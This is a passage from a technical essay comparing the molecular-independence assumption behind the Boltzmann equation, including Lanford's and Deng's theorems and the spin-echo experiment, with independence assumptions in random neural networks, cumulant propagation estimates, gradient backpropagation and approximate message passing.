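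*Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (2025) objects that the problem remains open, because a limit in which molecules fill none of the space cannot describe a dense fluid. The objection is right about dense fluids such as water, but Deng and colleagues claim only to have completed the route through Boltzmann's theory, which describes dilute gases. Bodineau and colleagues call the 2024 theorem a crucial advance. They list dense fluids and long-range forces between molecules as open problems. They also note that the derivation of the fluid equations assumes smooth flows, which excludes shock waves.

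Deng received a Fields Medal in July 2026 (Howlett 2026, *Four young mathematicians awarded the 2026 Fields Medals*). Spektrum's *Fields-Medaille 2026* links the award to this work.

### Do the theorems explain irreversibility?

Deng and colleagues suggest that their result can be seen as justifying the step from reversible mechanics to an irreversible equation, at least near equilibrium. The philosophers Jos Uffink and Giovanni Valente had examined the same idea for Lanford's theorem in 2015 and argued that nothing in the theorem distinguishes the past from the future. If the molecules are independent at time 0, they are still independent after their velocities are reversed, so the theorem also applies to the time before, and H falls in both directions from time 0.

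Vincent Ardourel replied in 2017 that the proof does contain an asymmetric step, because in the dilute limit it describes each colliding pair by its state before the collision. *Irreversibility and randomness* attributes much of this dispute to confusing whether the Boltzmann equation is irreversible with whether the theorem selects a direction of time. The equation is irreversible in that it fails for a gas whose velocities are reversed at a later time. But the theorem does not select a direction of time, and Grad had already written in 1958 that "there is no time's arrow".

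As in the wind-tree model, a reversed gas departs from the prediction because of its most recent collisions. At time 0, correlations are small for every state of a pair. Later they are small only in total, because pairs that have just collided are strongly correlated but make up a tiny share of all pairs. According to Bodineau and colleagues, mathematicians have known since Lanford's work that this weakening of the condition is an intrinsic part of the transition to irreversibility.

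The theorems therefore explain why gas molecules stay independent once they are independent. They assume that the molecules were independent at some moment, and don't explain why that moment should come at the beginning of an experiment rather than the end.

### Disturbance from outside

In the 1950s, more physicists supported Burbury's suggestion that outside disturbances keep restoring independence. Peter Bergmann and Joel Lebowitz (1955) modelled a system in contact with large heat reservoirs. Each reservoir molecule interacts with the system only once, so the system always meets molecules that are uncorrelated with it. John Blatt (1959) argued that no real gas is isolated, because the walls of its container constantly disturb it, and that these disturbances destroy the correlations that collisions create.

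Gases are sensitive enough for this. In air, a molecule travels about 200 times its own diameter between collisions. A small error in its direction grows about 200-fold with each collision, because it shifts the point of impact, which changes the direction of the rebound. An initial error of 10⁻³⁰ therefore becomes as large as 1 after about 13 collisions, which take a few billionths of a second. Even if someone could reverse all the velocities in a real gas, slight disturbances from outside would soon stop it from retracing its path.

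But the theorems of Lanford and of Deng and colleagues concern perfectly isolated molecules, so a dilute gas doesn't need outside disturbances to follow the Boltzmann equation. Goldstein and colleagues similarly point out that heat would flow from the hotter to the cooler parts of a body even in perfect isolation. The appeal to disturbances also needs an independence assumption. Bergmann and Lebowitz had to assume that the reservoir molecules arrive uncorrelated with the system, and we can ask what justifies that assumption, just as we can for the molecules of a gas.

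### The spin echo

An experiment Erwin Hahn reported in 1950 shows that a system can look disordered long before disturbances destroy its correlations. Some atomic nuclei act as tiny magnets that rotate about the direction of a magnetic field. Hahn used a radio pulse to make the nuclei in a sample rotate in step, which produced a measurable signal. The field varied slightly across the sample, so the nuclei rotated at different rates, fell out of step, and the signal faded. He then applied a second pulse, and the signal came back after a delay equal to the time between the two pulses.

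The calculation is simplest for a later version of the experiment, in which the second pulse reverses the sign of every angle. Let ω be the difference between a nucleus's rate and the average. After a time τ the nucleus is ahead of the average by an angle ωτ, and the pulse changes this to −ωτ. After a further time t the angle is ω(t − τ). At t = τ this is zero for every nucleus, so they are all back in step.

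If the rates follow a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the signal before the second pulse falls as exp(−σ²t²/2). At σt = 5, less than four millionths of it is left. Each angle still equals its rate ω times the elapsed time, so angle and rate are perfectly correlated, even though the angles would seem random to someone who measured only the signal. Anyone who assumed angle and rate were independent would predict that the second pulse has no effect.

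Disturbances eventually destroy this correlation. Neighbouring nuclei slightly change one another's rates, and molecules drift to places where the field is different. Hahn found that the echo weakened as he lengthened the time between the pulses. Suppose the signal fades within a millisecond, while disturbances reduce the echo by a factor of e every second. An echo after a hundredth of a second then keeps 99 percent of its strength, and one after three seconds keeps 5 percent. The signal fades because the nuclei rotate at different rates, and disturbances only limit how long it can be recovered.

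Blatt thought the echo supported his view, since it shows that a system can look disordered while still having correlations. In 1998, Katinka Ridderbos and Michael Redhead developed this argument against the coarse-grained approach to entropy, which describes a system only to a limited level of detail and so ignores the correlations that its motion creates. This approach cannot explain the echo, because it treats the nuclei just before the second pulse as if they had reached equilibrium. Ridderbos and Redhead concluded that only interaction with the environment can explain why correlations fade in ordinary thermodynamic systems.

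The experiment does not fully support this conclusion. The coarse-grained description correctly predicts that the signal will fade before the second pulse and stay faded if no second pulse comes. It fails after the second pulse, which revives the signal because it acts on every nucleus in the way needed to exploit the correlation between angle and rate. In an undisturbed dilute gas, the corresponding correlations are between molecules that have already collided, and those molecules almost never meet again.

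## How accurate is the assumption when the weights are random?

An untrained network resembles the variant of Kac's ring that gets new markers before every step, although network theorists do not make this comparison. Each layer's random weights are drawn separately, so a signal passes through each weight only once between input and output. (Calculating gradients breaks this pattern by sending information back through the same weights.) Neurons in an untrained network still become dependent because all the neurons in a layer receive the same activations, but for random weights we can calculate how strong this dependence is.

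### Why wide layers are nearly Gaussian

When the input is fixed and the weights are independent Gaussians, each signal in the first hidden layer is a weighted sum of fixed numbers, so it is exactly Gaussian. Different neurons have separate weights, so their signals are exactly independent. With one hidden layer of n neurons, the output is a sum of n small independent terms, one per neuron, and by the central limit theorem it approaches a Gaussian as n grows. Radford Neal showed in 1996 that the outputs for any finite set of inputs also become jointly Gaussian, which is the defining property of a Gaussian process.

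In deeper layers the terms in the sum are no longer independent, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) and *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) extended Neal's result to networks with many layers. *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) bounds the distance from the Gaussian limit for independent weights with any distribution that satisfies mild conditions, including the coin-toss weights of ±1. According to *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026), theorists understand the limit better than how quickly networks approach it as they get wider.

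In the limit of infinite width, the neurons in a layer are independent. Real networks have finite width, so assuming independence introduces an error that depends on both width and depth.

### Depth against width

Hanin (2022), in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, starts from an exact description of how neurons depend on one another. Once the activations x₁, …, xₙ of one layer are known, the signals in the next layer are independent Gaussians, and they all have the same variance. For a ReLU network with the standard weight variance of 2/n, this shared variance is

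V = (2/n)(x₁² + … + xₙ²).

V differs from one draw of the weights to the next. This variation causes the dependence that Long and Sedghi found in the second layer, where signals are uncorrelated but their squares are correlated. The same holds in every later layer.

In a ReLU network, each layer multiplies V by the average of n independent random terms. Each term has mean 1 and variance 5, so the average has mean 1 and variance 5/n. After L hidden layers, the variance of V divided by the square of its mean is therefore

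(1 + 5/n)ᴸ − 1,

which is about 5L/n as long as L is much smaller than n. The table gives this quantity and the resulting correlation between the squares of two signals.

| Width n | Hidden layers L | L/n | Relative variance of V | Correlation of squared signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2 | 0.008 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 256 | 4 | 0.016 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 0.016 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 256 | 8 | 0.031 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
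| 256 | 64 | 0.25 | 2.4 | 0.26 |
| 256 | 256 | 1 | 140 | 0.33 |

The network with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons has the same values as the one with 4 layers of 256 neurons, because to a good approximation the values depend only on the ratio L/n, which Hanin calls the effective depth. For the smooth activation function tanh, the relative variance also grows in proportion to L/n, but with a factor of 2/3 instead of 5.

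When the depth L and width n are both large, a ReLU network's output for a fixed input is approximately a Gaussian multiplied by an independent random scale whose logarithm is also Gaussian. If L equals n, half of all networks have a scale below 29 percent of the intended one. The mean square of the signals, averaged over the random weights, still exactly equals the value set by He and colleagues' recipe, but a few networks with extremely large signals raise it to that value, so it describes hardly any individual network.

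*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* distinguishes three cases. As L/n goes to zero, neurons stop influencing one another and independence is a good description. If L/n is small but not zero, neurons interact weakly, and corrections of order 1/n are enough to account for the interactions. If L/n is large, networks vary so much from one draw of the weights to the next that no simple description works. The book places most networks used in practice in the second case.

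In a network with random weights, two neurons in the second layer are nearly independent even though both take input from every neuron in the first. Their dependence is weak because each of those n neurons contributes only about 1/n of the shared variance, and the random fluctuations mostly average out. In a dilute gas, by contrast, two molecules about to collide are nearly independent because their histories rarely overlap.

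### One network, two inputs

The Gaussian limit makes different neurons independent, but it allows one neuron's signals for two different inputs to be correlated. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out when this correlation disappears. They were looking for random networks that behave like random functions, on which to test a conjecture from ARC about whether very unlikely behaviour always has a short explanation. Their answer is that, in a wide and deep network with suitably scaled weights, outputs for different inputs are nearly independent exactly when the activation function φ is nonlinear and has zero mean under a standard Gaussian:

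E[φ(Z)] = 0.

To see why, let k be the correlation, over random weights, between a neuron's signals for two inputs. In the next layer the correlation is

C(k) = E[φ(U)φ(V)] / E[φ(Z)²],

where U and V are now standard Gaussians with correlation k. This function can be written as a power series,

C(k) = c₀ + c₁k + c₂k² + …,

with no negative coefficients. The coefficients add up to 1, because two identical inputs always produce identical signals and so C(1) = 1. The constant term c₀ is E[φ(Z)]²/E[φ(Z)²].

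If φ has zero mean, then c₀ = 0 and C(k) is a weighted average of k, k², k³ and so on. For k between 0 and 1, the higher powers are smaller than k. If φ is nonlinear, at least one of them has positive weight, so the correlation shrinks at every layer and approaches zero exponentially fast. Negative correlations approach zero too. If φ has a nonzero mean, c₀ is positive, so two inputs with uncorrelated signals at one layer have correlated signals at the next.

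Plain ReLU fails the condition because its activations are never negative. For a standard Gaussian signal, their mean is 0.399 and c₀ = 1/π, or about 0.32. The next neuron takes a weighted sum of the activations, so their positive means add the same amount to its signal for every input. Subtracting 0.399 from ReLU's output removes this common part and satisfies the condition. Tanh already satisfies it, but GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, does not.

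The table follows two inputs whose signals start with a correlation of 0.5, in the limit of infinite width.

| Further layers | Plain ReLU | Shifted ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.08 |

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, saw the effect of this common part in simulations of random ReLU networks with 100 neurons per layer. At every depth, neurons were on for half the inputs on average. If a neuron's responses to two inputs were independent, it would be on for both in a quarter of input pairs, but the measured share rose with depth. By layer 50 of an ordinary network, neurons were on for either all inputs or none. Batch normalization, which shifts and rescales each neuron's signals to have mean 0 and variance 1 over a batch of inputs, brought the share back to a quarter.

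Dunbar and Aaronson's condition applies only to very wide networks. A finite width n adds corrections of order 1/n. Because the correlations shrink exponentially with depth, the width generally has to grow exponentially with depth to keep the corrections smaller than the correlations. Their calculation uses the expansion from *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* and assumes that terms of order 1/n² stay small.

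### From random weights to random inputs

The correlation between two inputs also determines how large a network's average output is. If we square a network's average output over all inputs, then average over random weights, we get the covariance between the outputs for two inputs, averaged over all pairs of inputs. Two random Gaussian inputs with many components are nearly uncorrelated, so we can start from k = 0 and apply C once per hidden layer. For plain ReLU, the correlation is 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two, 0.68 after four and 0.83 after eight.

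In a wide ReLU network with four hidden layers, the square of the average output is typically about 68 percent of the output's mean square, and the other 32 percent is variance across inputs. With a zero-mean activation function, the average output would be close to zero.

Knowing the typical size of the average output isn't enough to determine its value in a particular network. Wu and colleagues try to find that value, so from here on the weights are fixed and the inputs are random Gaussians.

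As with the coin-toss weights, the signals of two neurons in the first layer have a correlation of about 1/√n. Wu and colleagues prove that correlations in later layers are also of order 1/√n, for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions. A rough calculation shows why. The covariance of two signals in the next layer is the sum of wⱼvₖSⱼₖ over all j and k, where wⱼ and vₖ are the weights of the two neurons and Sⱼₖ is the covariance of activations j and k. Because the weights have random signs, the cross terms mostly cancel when this sum is squared, leaving the sum of the squared terms. Each product wⱼvₖ has size about 1/n. S has n entries of order 1 on its diagonal and about n² entries of order 1/√n off it, so the squared entries in each group sum to about n. The squared covariance is therefore about n/n², or 1/n, and the covariance is about 1/√n.

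The same kind of cancellation makes it fairly safe to ignore these correlations. The exact variance of a signal is the sum of wⱼwₖSⱼₖ over all j and k, and assuming uncorrelated activations drops the terms where j ≠ k. There are about n² of these terms, each of size n⁻³ᐟ². With random signs, they add up to about 1/√n, or 1/16 at width 256. If they all had the same sign, they would add up to about √n, or 16, which is far more than the sum of the terms that are kept.

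The signs are random because the weights wⱼ are independent of S, which depends only on earlier layers. So the assumption that activations are uncorrelated is wrong for almost every pair, but this matters little as long as the next layer's weights are independent of the errors.

### Cumulant propagation

ARC introduced cumulant propagation in 2022 to improve step by step on assuming pure independence. The algorithm starts with the known distribution of the inputs and approximates the cumulants of the signals and activations one layer at a time until it reaches the output. It tracks cumulants up to order K.

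With K = 1, the algorithm treats all neurons in a layer as uncorrelated. It keeps the mean of each activation and a single number for their average variance. At each layer it does the following:

- It multiplies the means by the weights and adds them up to get the mean μ of each signal.
- It multiplies the average variance by the sum of the neuron's squared weights to get the variance s² of its signal.
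- It treats the signal as Gaussian and calculates the mean and variance of the activation exactly.

When a ReLU receives a Gaussian signal with mean μ and standard deviation s, its mean activation is μΦ(μ/s) + s g(μ/s), where g and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. In a wide network with weight variance 2/n, first-layer signals have mean 0 and variance about 2, so the activations have mean 0.56 and variance 0.68. Second-layer signals have variance about 1.36, and their means differ from neuron to neuron, with a typical size of 0.8. The mean activation is 0.97 for a neuron with a mean signal of +0.8 and 0.17 for one with a mean signal of −0.8. These differences come from the particular weights, so averaging over weights would remove them.

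With K = 2, the algorithm also keeps the covariance of every pair of neurons. The linear step turns the covariance matrix Σ into WΣWᵀ. At a ReLU, the algorithm multiplies the covariance of two different neurons by the product of their probabilities of being on. For signals with mean zero, each probability is 1/2, so the factor is 1/4, which gives the leading term r/4 in the series of Wright and colleagues.

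K = 3 and K = 4 add third- and fourth-order cumulants. The linear step multiplies each cumulant by one weight for every neuron index in it and sums the results. At the activation function, the algorithm expands each new cumulant as a series of products of old ones and cuts off the series once the remaining terms are small enough.

### When the same neuron appears twice

How quickly the series shrinks depends on whether it involves different neurons. For two jointly Gaussian signals Zᵢ and Zⱼ, it is

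Cov(φ(Zᵢ), φ(Zⱼ)) = a₁b₁c + a₂b₂c²/2! + a₃b₃c³/3! + …,

where c is the covariance of the signals, and the coefficients aₖ and bₖ depend on φ and on the mean and variance of each signal. For two different neurons c is about 1/√n, so each further power of c is smaller by that factor. But for a single neuron, i = j and c is the signal's variance, which doesn't shrink with width.

For ReLUs with standard Gaussian signals, the first term of the series is about 2 percent too low for two neurons with correlation 1/16, and the error shrinks as the network gets wider. For the variance of a single activation, the first term gives 0.25, which is 27 percent below the true value of 0.341 at any width.

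These errors in the variances don't cancel either, because each one reaches the next layer multiplied by a squared weight, which is never negative. The errors of all n neurons therefore add up. Errors in the covariances tend to cancel, since the product of two different weights that multiplies them is as often negative as positive.

Wu and colleagues therefore calculate repeated terms separately. They get the variance of an activation X from the mean of X², which is a one-dimensional integral that they can do exactly for a ReLU. For higher orders they treat powers of an activation as quantities in their own right. For example, the third-order cumulant that contains X₁ twice and X₂ once equals

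Cov(X₁², X₂) − 2E[X₁]Cov(X₁, X₂),

in which X₁² and X₂ belong to different neurons, so the series converges quickly again.

Repetition also affects which cumulants to keep. The table gives typical sizes, up to constants, for signals in a random network with fixed weights.

| Cumulant of the signals | Order | Typical size | At width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of one neuron | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of one neuron | 2 | 1 | 1 |
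| Covariance of two neurons | 2 | 1/√n | 1/16 |
| Any third-order cumulant | 3 | 1/n | 1/256 |
| Two neurons, each appearing twice | 4 | 1/n | 1/256 |
| Four different neurons | 4 | n⁻³ᐟ² | 1/4,096 |

A fourth-order cumulant in which two neurons each appear twice measures roughly how much their squares vary together. These cumulants are as large as the third-order ones, so when K = 3 the algorithm also keeps one number for their sum, just as it keeps the average variance when K = 1.

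Wu and colleagues removed these corrections to test whether they were necessary. On networks with four hidden layers, the mean squared error of the full algorithm fell roughly as 1/nᴷ once the networks were wide enough. Without the corrections, the error stopped shrinking as width increased, and the algorithm was no longer competitive with sampling. So the estimate can be accurate even when the algorithm assumes that different neurons are independent, but the algorithm has to treat the relation between a neuron's activation and its own square exactly.

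### The theorem

The usual way to estimate an average output is to run random inputs through the network and average the results. Reaching a mean squared error of ε² takes about 1/ε² inputs. Each input requires about n² operations when the depth is fixed, so the total time is of order n²/ε².

Wu and colleagues prove that the basic version of cumulant propagation matches this time. A faster version stores the higher-order cumulants in a compressed form and needs only

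time of order n/ε²,

which is n times faster than sampling. This gain requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n², so it applies only to estimates at least about as accurate as n² samples would give. The proofs assume a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. ReLU is not a polynomial, although the researchers expect to be able to extend the result to it.

The error in the theorem is an average over random weights, but each estimate is for a single network. The average still limits how many networks can have large errors. If the mean squared error is ε², at most one network in a hundred can have an error larger than 10ε. The theorem does not identify those networks, and someone who chose the weights deliberately could choose one of them.

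### Experiments at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested whether the advantage appears at realistic widths, using random ReLU networks with up to 256 neurons per layer and 2 to 12 hidden layers. They compared each estimate with an average over about 17 billion sampled inputs and counted the arithmetic operations each method used.

| Hidden layers, at width 256 | Fastest versions compared with sampling |
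|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times better |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

Even K = 1 is useful. It takes about 4n²L operations, roughly as many as running the network on two inputs, and its mean squared error shrinks as 1/n. The number of samples needed to match it therefore grows in proportion to the width.

The faster algorithm loses its advantage over sampling by eight layers because its error grows with depth, while sampling's does not. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its mean squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the depth and n is the width. Their measurements roughly follow Lᴷ in deeper networks. With K = 4, going from two layers to eight would multiply the error by 4⁴ = 256. The compute the algorithm needs also grows faster with depth than the compute sampling needs.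 Together these effects reduce its advantage by a factor of roughly 1,000, which is about the size of its advantage at two layers.

Higher orders can also make the estimate worse in narrow networks. In the (L/n)ᴷ rule, the constant in front grows with K, so raising K helps only while L/n is small enough to outweigh that growth. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a summary of the work, says the researchers don't know how to match sampling when depth grows in proportion to width.

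Counting arithmetic operations somewhat overstates the new method's advantage. When compared by running time, it still beat sampling in networks with two hidden layers but often did worse in deeper ones, partly because the researchers had not optimized their code. The results for GELU and tanh networks were similar to those for ReLU. The tanh networks needed bias terms, constants added to each signal, because without them the average output is exactly zero by symmetry.

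### Rare events

An approximation that is good enough for an average can still fail for rare events. Suppose a signal is almost Gaussian but slightly skewed, with a standardized third cumulant of 0.05. To first order, the skew makes a value more than three standard deviations above the mean about 22 percent more likely, and a value more than five standard deviations above the mean twice as likely.

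Wu and colleagues tested this on 205 random networks of width 256 with four hidden layers. They replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if the signal is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so its average output is the probability that the signal exceeds 3. They compared cumulant propagation with K = 3 against sampling 5,695 inputs, which took a similar number of operations. Sampling is of little use for probabilities well below 1 in 5,695, but cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30 percent for probabilities of about 2 in a million, 100 times lower.

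They also tried estimating the mean and variance of the last signal and treating it as Gaussian. This did worse than cumulant propagation. The error was about the same whether the mean and variance came from sampling or from cumulant propagation, so most of it came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants. Estimating the third cumulant by sampling helped, but calculating it from the weights worked better. Cumulant propagation outperformed the other methods down to probabilities of about 2 in 100 million. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

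## What goes wrong when the same weights are used twice?

Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients, starts from the loss and works back through the network one layer at a time. If δᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to signal i in one layer, the derivative for neuron j in the layer before is

φ′(zⱼ) × (sum over i of Wᵢⱼ δᵢ),

where zⱼ is the signal of neuron j and φ′ is the slope of the activation function. The forward pass, from input to output, multiplies by the same weights Wᵢⱼ but sums over j. In matrix terms, the forward pass multiplies by W and the backward pass by its transpose Wᵀ, which contains the same numbers with rows and columns exchanged.

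### The gradient independence assumption

The typical size of the gradients would be easy to calculate if Wᵢⱼ and δᵢ were independent. They are not, because δᵢ contains the slope φ′(zᵢ), and the signal zᵢ is a sum that includes Wᵢⱼ. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem in *Deep Information Propagation* by treating the backward weights as a separate random draw. They noted a resemblance to feedback alignment, a training method that actually uses separate random weights for the backward pass.

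With this replacement, each layer multiplies the mean squared gradient by

χ = σ² E[φ′(z)²],

where σ²/n is the variance of the weights. For a ReLU network with He and colleagues' recipe, σ² is 2 and the slope is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so χ = 1 and gradients keep their size. If χ were 1.1, 240 layers would multiply the mean squared gradient by about 9 billion.

Schoenholz and colleagues tested the formula on random networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons, using images of handwritten digits. The gradients grew or shrank exponentially with depth, at close to the predicted rates. The researchers attributed the largest deviations, which came near χ = 1, mainly to the networks' finite size.

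Other papers adopted the assumption, including *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). In *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019), Yang, Pennington and colleagues also found excellent agreement with simulations, although they had no proof that the assumption was valid for batch-normalized networks.

### The smallest failure

Let W be a random n × n matrix whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance 1/n, and let x be a fixed list of n numbers. Multiplying x by W roughly preserves its length. If we then multiply by Wᵀ, component i of the result is

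(sum over k of Wₖᵢ²) xᵢ + (sum over k and all j ≠ i of WₖᵢWₖⱼxⱼ).

The first bracket contains n squares that average 1/n, so it is close to 1 and the first term is close to xᵢ. The products in the second bracket have random signs and add up to noise. *Tensor Programs III* (Yang, 2020) summarizes this as WᵀWx ≈ x + g, where g is a Gaussian vector that is independent of x and has about the same length as x.

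The overlap of two lists is the sum of the products of their matching components. WᵀWx has an overlap of about |x|² with x and a squared length of about 2|x|². If we replace Wᵀ with the transpose of an independent copy of W, the squared weights that multiply each component of x become products of unrelated weights, which average to zero. The average overlap with x is then zero, and the squared length is about |x|², half the true value.

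The correlations between different neurons in a random network shrink as 1/√n, but the effect of reusing the same weights stays the same size at every width. Reuse squares the weights, and squares are never negative, so n small contributions add up instead of cancelling. The same happens when a neuron appears twice in a cumulant.

When W is applied twice in the same direction, the result has almost no overlap with the input. The average overlap of WWx with x is only |x|²/n, because only the weights on the matrix's diagonal are multiplied by themselves. But treating the two uses as independent can still cause errors. Suppose that each of two layers adds Wx to its input x, as in a simplified residual network. If both layers share W, the output is x + 2Wx + WWx. These three parts are nearly perpendicular, so the squared length is about (1 + 4 + 1)|x|² = 6|x|². With separate matrices, the output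 has four nearly perpendicular parts of equal length, so the squared length is about 4|x|².

Yang (2019), in *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing*, uses a residual network with shared weights as the simplest case where the two calculations disagree. The calculations agree for simple recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step of a sequence, but they don't always agree for recurrent networks with gates that control what passes from one step to the next.

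### Why the gradients still come out right

The simulations agreed with the assumption because of the networks' last layer. Yang (2020), in *Tensor Programs II*, proves that the assumption gives correct gradient covariances in the limit of infinite width if the network passes the Simple GIA Check (gradient independence assumption). The check requires the readout weights, which combine the last hidden layer's activations into the output, to have mean zero, be independent of all other parameters, and appear nowhere else in the network.

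The result covers nearly all standard architectures. It also covers the neural tangent kernel, the dot product of the output's gradients at two inputs, which determines how much a small training step on one input changes the output for the other. In the limit, the relevant averages over neurons converge within each random network, so the result doesn't rely on errors cancelling out across networks.

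Yang's counterexample is a network that fails the check. Its first hidden layer has n activations, all equal to 1. The second layer's signals are h = Wx, its activation function squares them, and the output is their plain average. The derivatives with respect to the second layer's signals are 2h, leaving out a factor of 1/n. Passing them back through Wᵀ gives

2WᵀWx ≈ 2x + 2g,

so the derivatives in the first layer have mean 2. Under the independence assumption, their mean would be zero.

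If we replace the plain average with a sum weighted by random readout weights vₖ with mean 0 and variance 1, the echo returning to neuron i becomes 2xᵢ times the sum of vₖWₖᵢ² over k. Each of the n return routes now has a random sign, so the echo averages zero and its typical size shrinks as 1/√n. The table compares the two cases for Gaussian weights, omitting the output's overall scale.

| Output of the network | Mean derivative, assumed | Mean derivative, true | Mean square, assumed | Mean square, true at width 256 |
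|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the neurons | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8.02 |
| Random readout weights | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4.03 |

Simulations of networks with random readout weights would therefore not have revealed the problem. In his 2019 paper, Yang also compared the infinite-width theory with simulations of a 1,000-neuron LSTM (a gated recurrent network) with a random readout. The predicted gradient sizes matched the simulated averages so closely that the theoretical curves covered them.

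These results hold for a fixed number of layers. *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022) studies networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width. There the assumption still gives the correct average growth of squared gradients between layers. But it gives the wrong average for the product of that growth and the growth of squared activations, and the error does not vanish in the limit. This error matters for training because the neural tangent kernel is a sum of products of gradients and activations.

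### Correcting for the echo

When a network fails the check, we can calculate the echo and add it back. *Tensor Programs III* gives a general rule for random weights. Multiplying any list by Wᵀ produces the Gaussian part that the independence assumption predicts, plus a combination of earlier lists that W has already acted on. For a single layer with weight variance 1/n, the rule is

Wᵀφ(Wx) ≈ g + c x, with c = E[φ′(z)].

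We can find the coefficient c by tracing one input, xᵢ, through the matrix and back. It contributes Wₖᵢxᵢ to signal k, which changes activation k by about φ′(zₖ)Wₖᵢxᵢ. The return pass multiplies this change by Wₖᵢ again, and summing over k gives the average slope of φ times xᵢ.

For a ReLU, c is 1/2, so the squared length of the result is 3/4 of |x|². With an independent copy of the weights, it would be 1/2 of |x|². In backpropagation with a random readout, the quantity being averaged also has a factor vₖ with mean zero, so the correction vanishes.

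To see why a single correction is enough, suppose a calculation has used a Gaussian matrix W once, to find y = Wx. This result determines what W does to x but reveals nothing about what it does to directions perpendicular to x. It follows that

Wᵀy = (|y|²/|x|²) x + a fresh random part perpendicular to x.

This is exact at any width. We need to assume independence only for the part of the matrix that the calculation has not yet used. *A unifying tutorial on Approximate Message Passing* (Feng, Venkataramanan and colleagues, 2021) traces this conditioning argument to Erwin Bolthausen's work on spin glasses, a type of magnetic material. Yang's proofs use the same argument.

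David Thouless, Philip Anderson and Richard Palmer had corrected for the same kind of echo in their 1977 theory of spin glasses. The atoms in their model act as small magnets, and each pair has a random coupling Jᵢⱼ with variance s²/n that works equally in both directions. A naive calculation sets the average magnetization mᵢ of atom i from the field of its neighbours, the sum of Jᵢⱼmⱼ. But part of each neighbour's magnetization is a response to atom i, and it returns to atom i through the same coupling. Thouless, Anderson and Palmer subtracted this part:

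mᵢ = tanh(sum over j of Jᵢⱼmⱼ − s²(1 − q)mᵢ),

where q is the average of mⱼ² and the temperature is 1. Physicists call the subtracted part the Onsager term, after Lars Onsager.

Approximate message passing applies this idea to recovering an unknown list x from noisy measurements y = Ax + noise, where A is a known random matrix. At each step the algorithm calculates a residual, the part of the measurements that its current estimate does not explain. It multiplies the residual by Aᵀ, adds the result to the estimate, and removes some of the noise, for example by setting small entries to zero.

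Schniter (2019), in *A Simple Derivation of AMP and its State Evolution via First-Order Cancellation*, explains that without a correction, the errors are predictable if the matrix is new at every step but not if it stays fixed. The Onsager term restores the predictable behaviour for a fixed matrix:

new residual = y − A × estimate + (k/m) × previous residual,

where m is the number of measurements and k is the number of nonzero entries in the estimate. With 1,000 measurements and 100 nonzero entries, the correction adds back a tenth of the previous residual. The estimate, just before the step that removes noise, then behaves like the true list plus independent Gaussian noise. *Deriving Approximate Message Passing from the Convex Gaussian Min-Max Theorem* (2026) describes the term as cancelling the correlation between the current estimate and the matrix. More general versions, such as the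 one in *Generalized Orthogonal Approximate Message-Passing for Sublinear Sparsity* (2025), need corrections from all previous steps.

This correction requires the matrix to be random, not just to have entries of the right size. Schniter notes that approximate message passing often diverges when it uses structured matrices, such as Fourier matrices, to recover natural images. He also considers a matrix whose signs match those of the list it multiplies. If a row has 256 weights of size 1/16 and the list has 256 entries of ±1, random signs give a sum of typical size 1, while matching signs give 16. Training can create such a match because it adjusts the weights to the data.

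### How far the comparison with recollisions goes

*Message-passing algorithms for synchronization problems over compact groups* (2016) derives the Onsager term from an algorithm in which no message may go straight back to its sender. That algorithm tracks about n² messages. Allowing messages to return and subtracting their effect means tracking only about n messages.

A message that goes straight back resembles a recollision in a gas, although this comparison does not appear in the literature on message passing. In both cases, the first encounter creates a correlation that causes an error only if the same parts meet again. Backpropagation resembles a gas after Loschmidt's reversal even more closely, because it sends information back through every connection the forward pass has just used. However, reversing a gas restores its earlier state exactly, while multiplying x by WᵀW gives x plus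 an equal amount of noise.

Independence is a good approximation in a dilute gas because recollisions are rare, but in a network of width n, every connection returns part of the signal. Each part shrinks as 1/n, but there are n of them, so the total does not shrink with width unless the parts have random signs. The proofs for dilute gases are therefore no reason to expect that greater width alone will remove the echo.

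### The first training step

Random readout weights provide those signs at initialization, but one step of gradient descent breaks the conditions of the Simple GIA Check. The gradient for the hidden weights contains the readout weights v, so after the step v also appears inside the hidden layers. The step also changes v by an amount that depends on the hidden activations, so v is no longer independent of the other weights. Freezing v would prevent this change to v, but v would still appear inside the hidden layers.

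A small linear example shows how much this matters. Let the output be the sum of vₖhₖ, where h = Wx. The derivatives of the output with respect to x are Wᵀv, so a training step that raises the output shifts x by εWᵀv, where ε is a small number. The next forward pass multiplies this shift by W and then combines the result with v. The output rises by

ε|Wᵀv|² ≈ εn,

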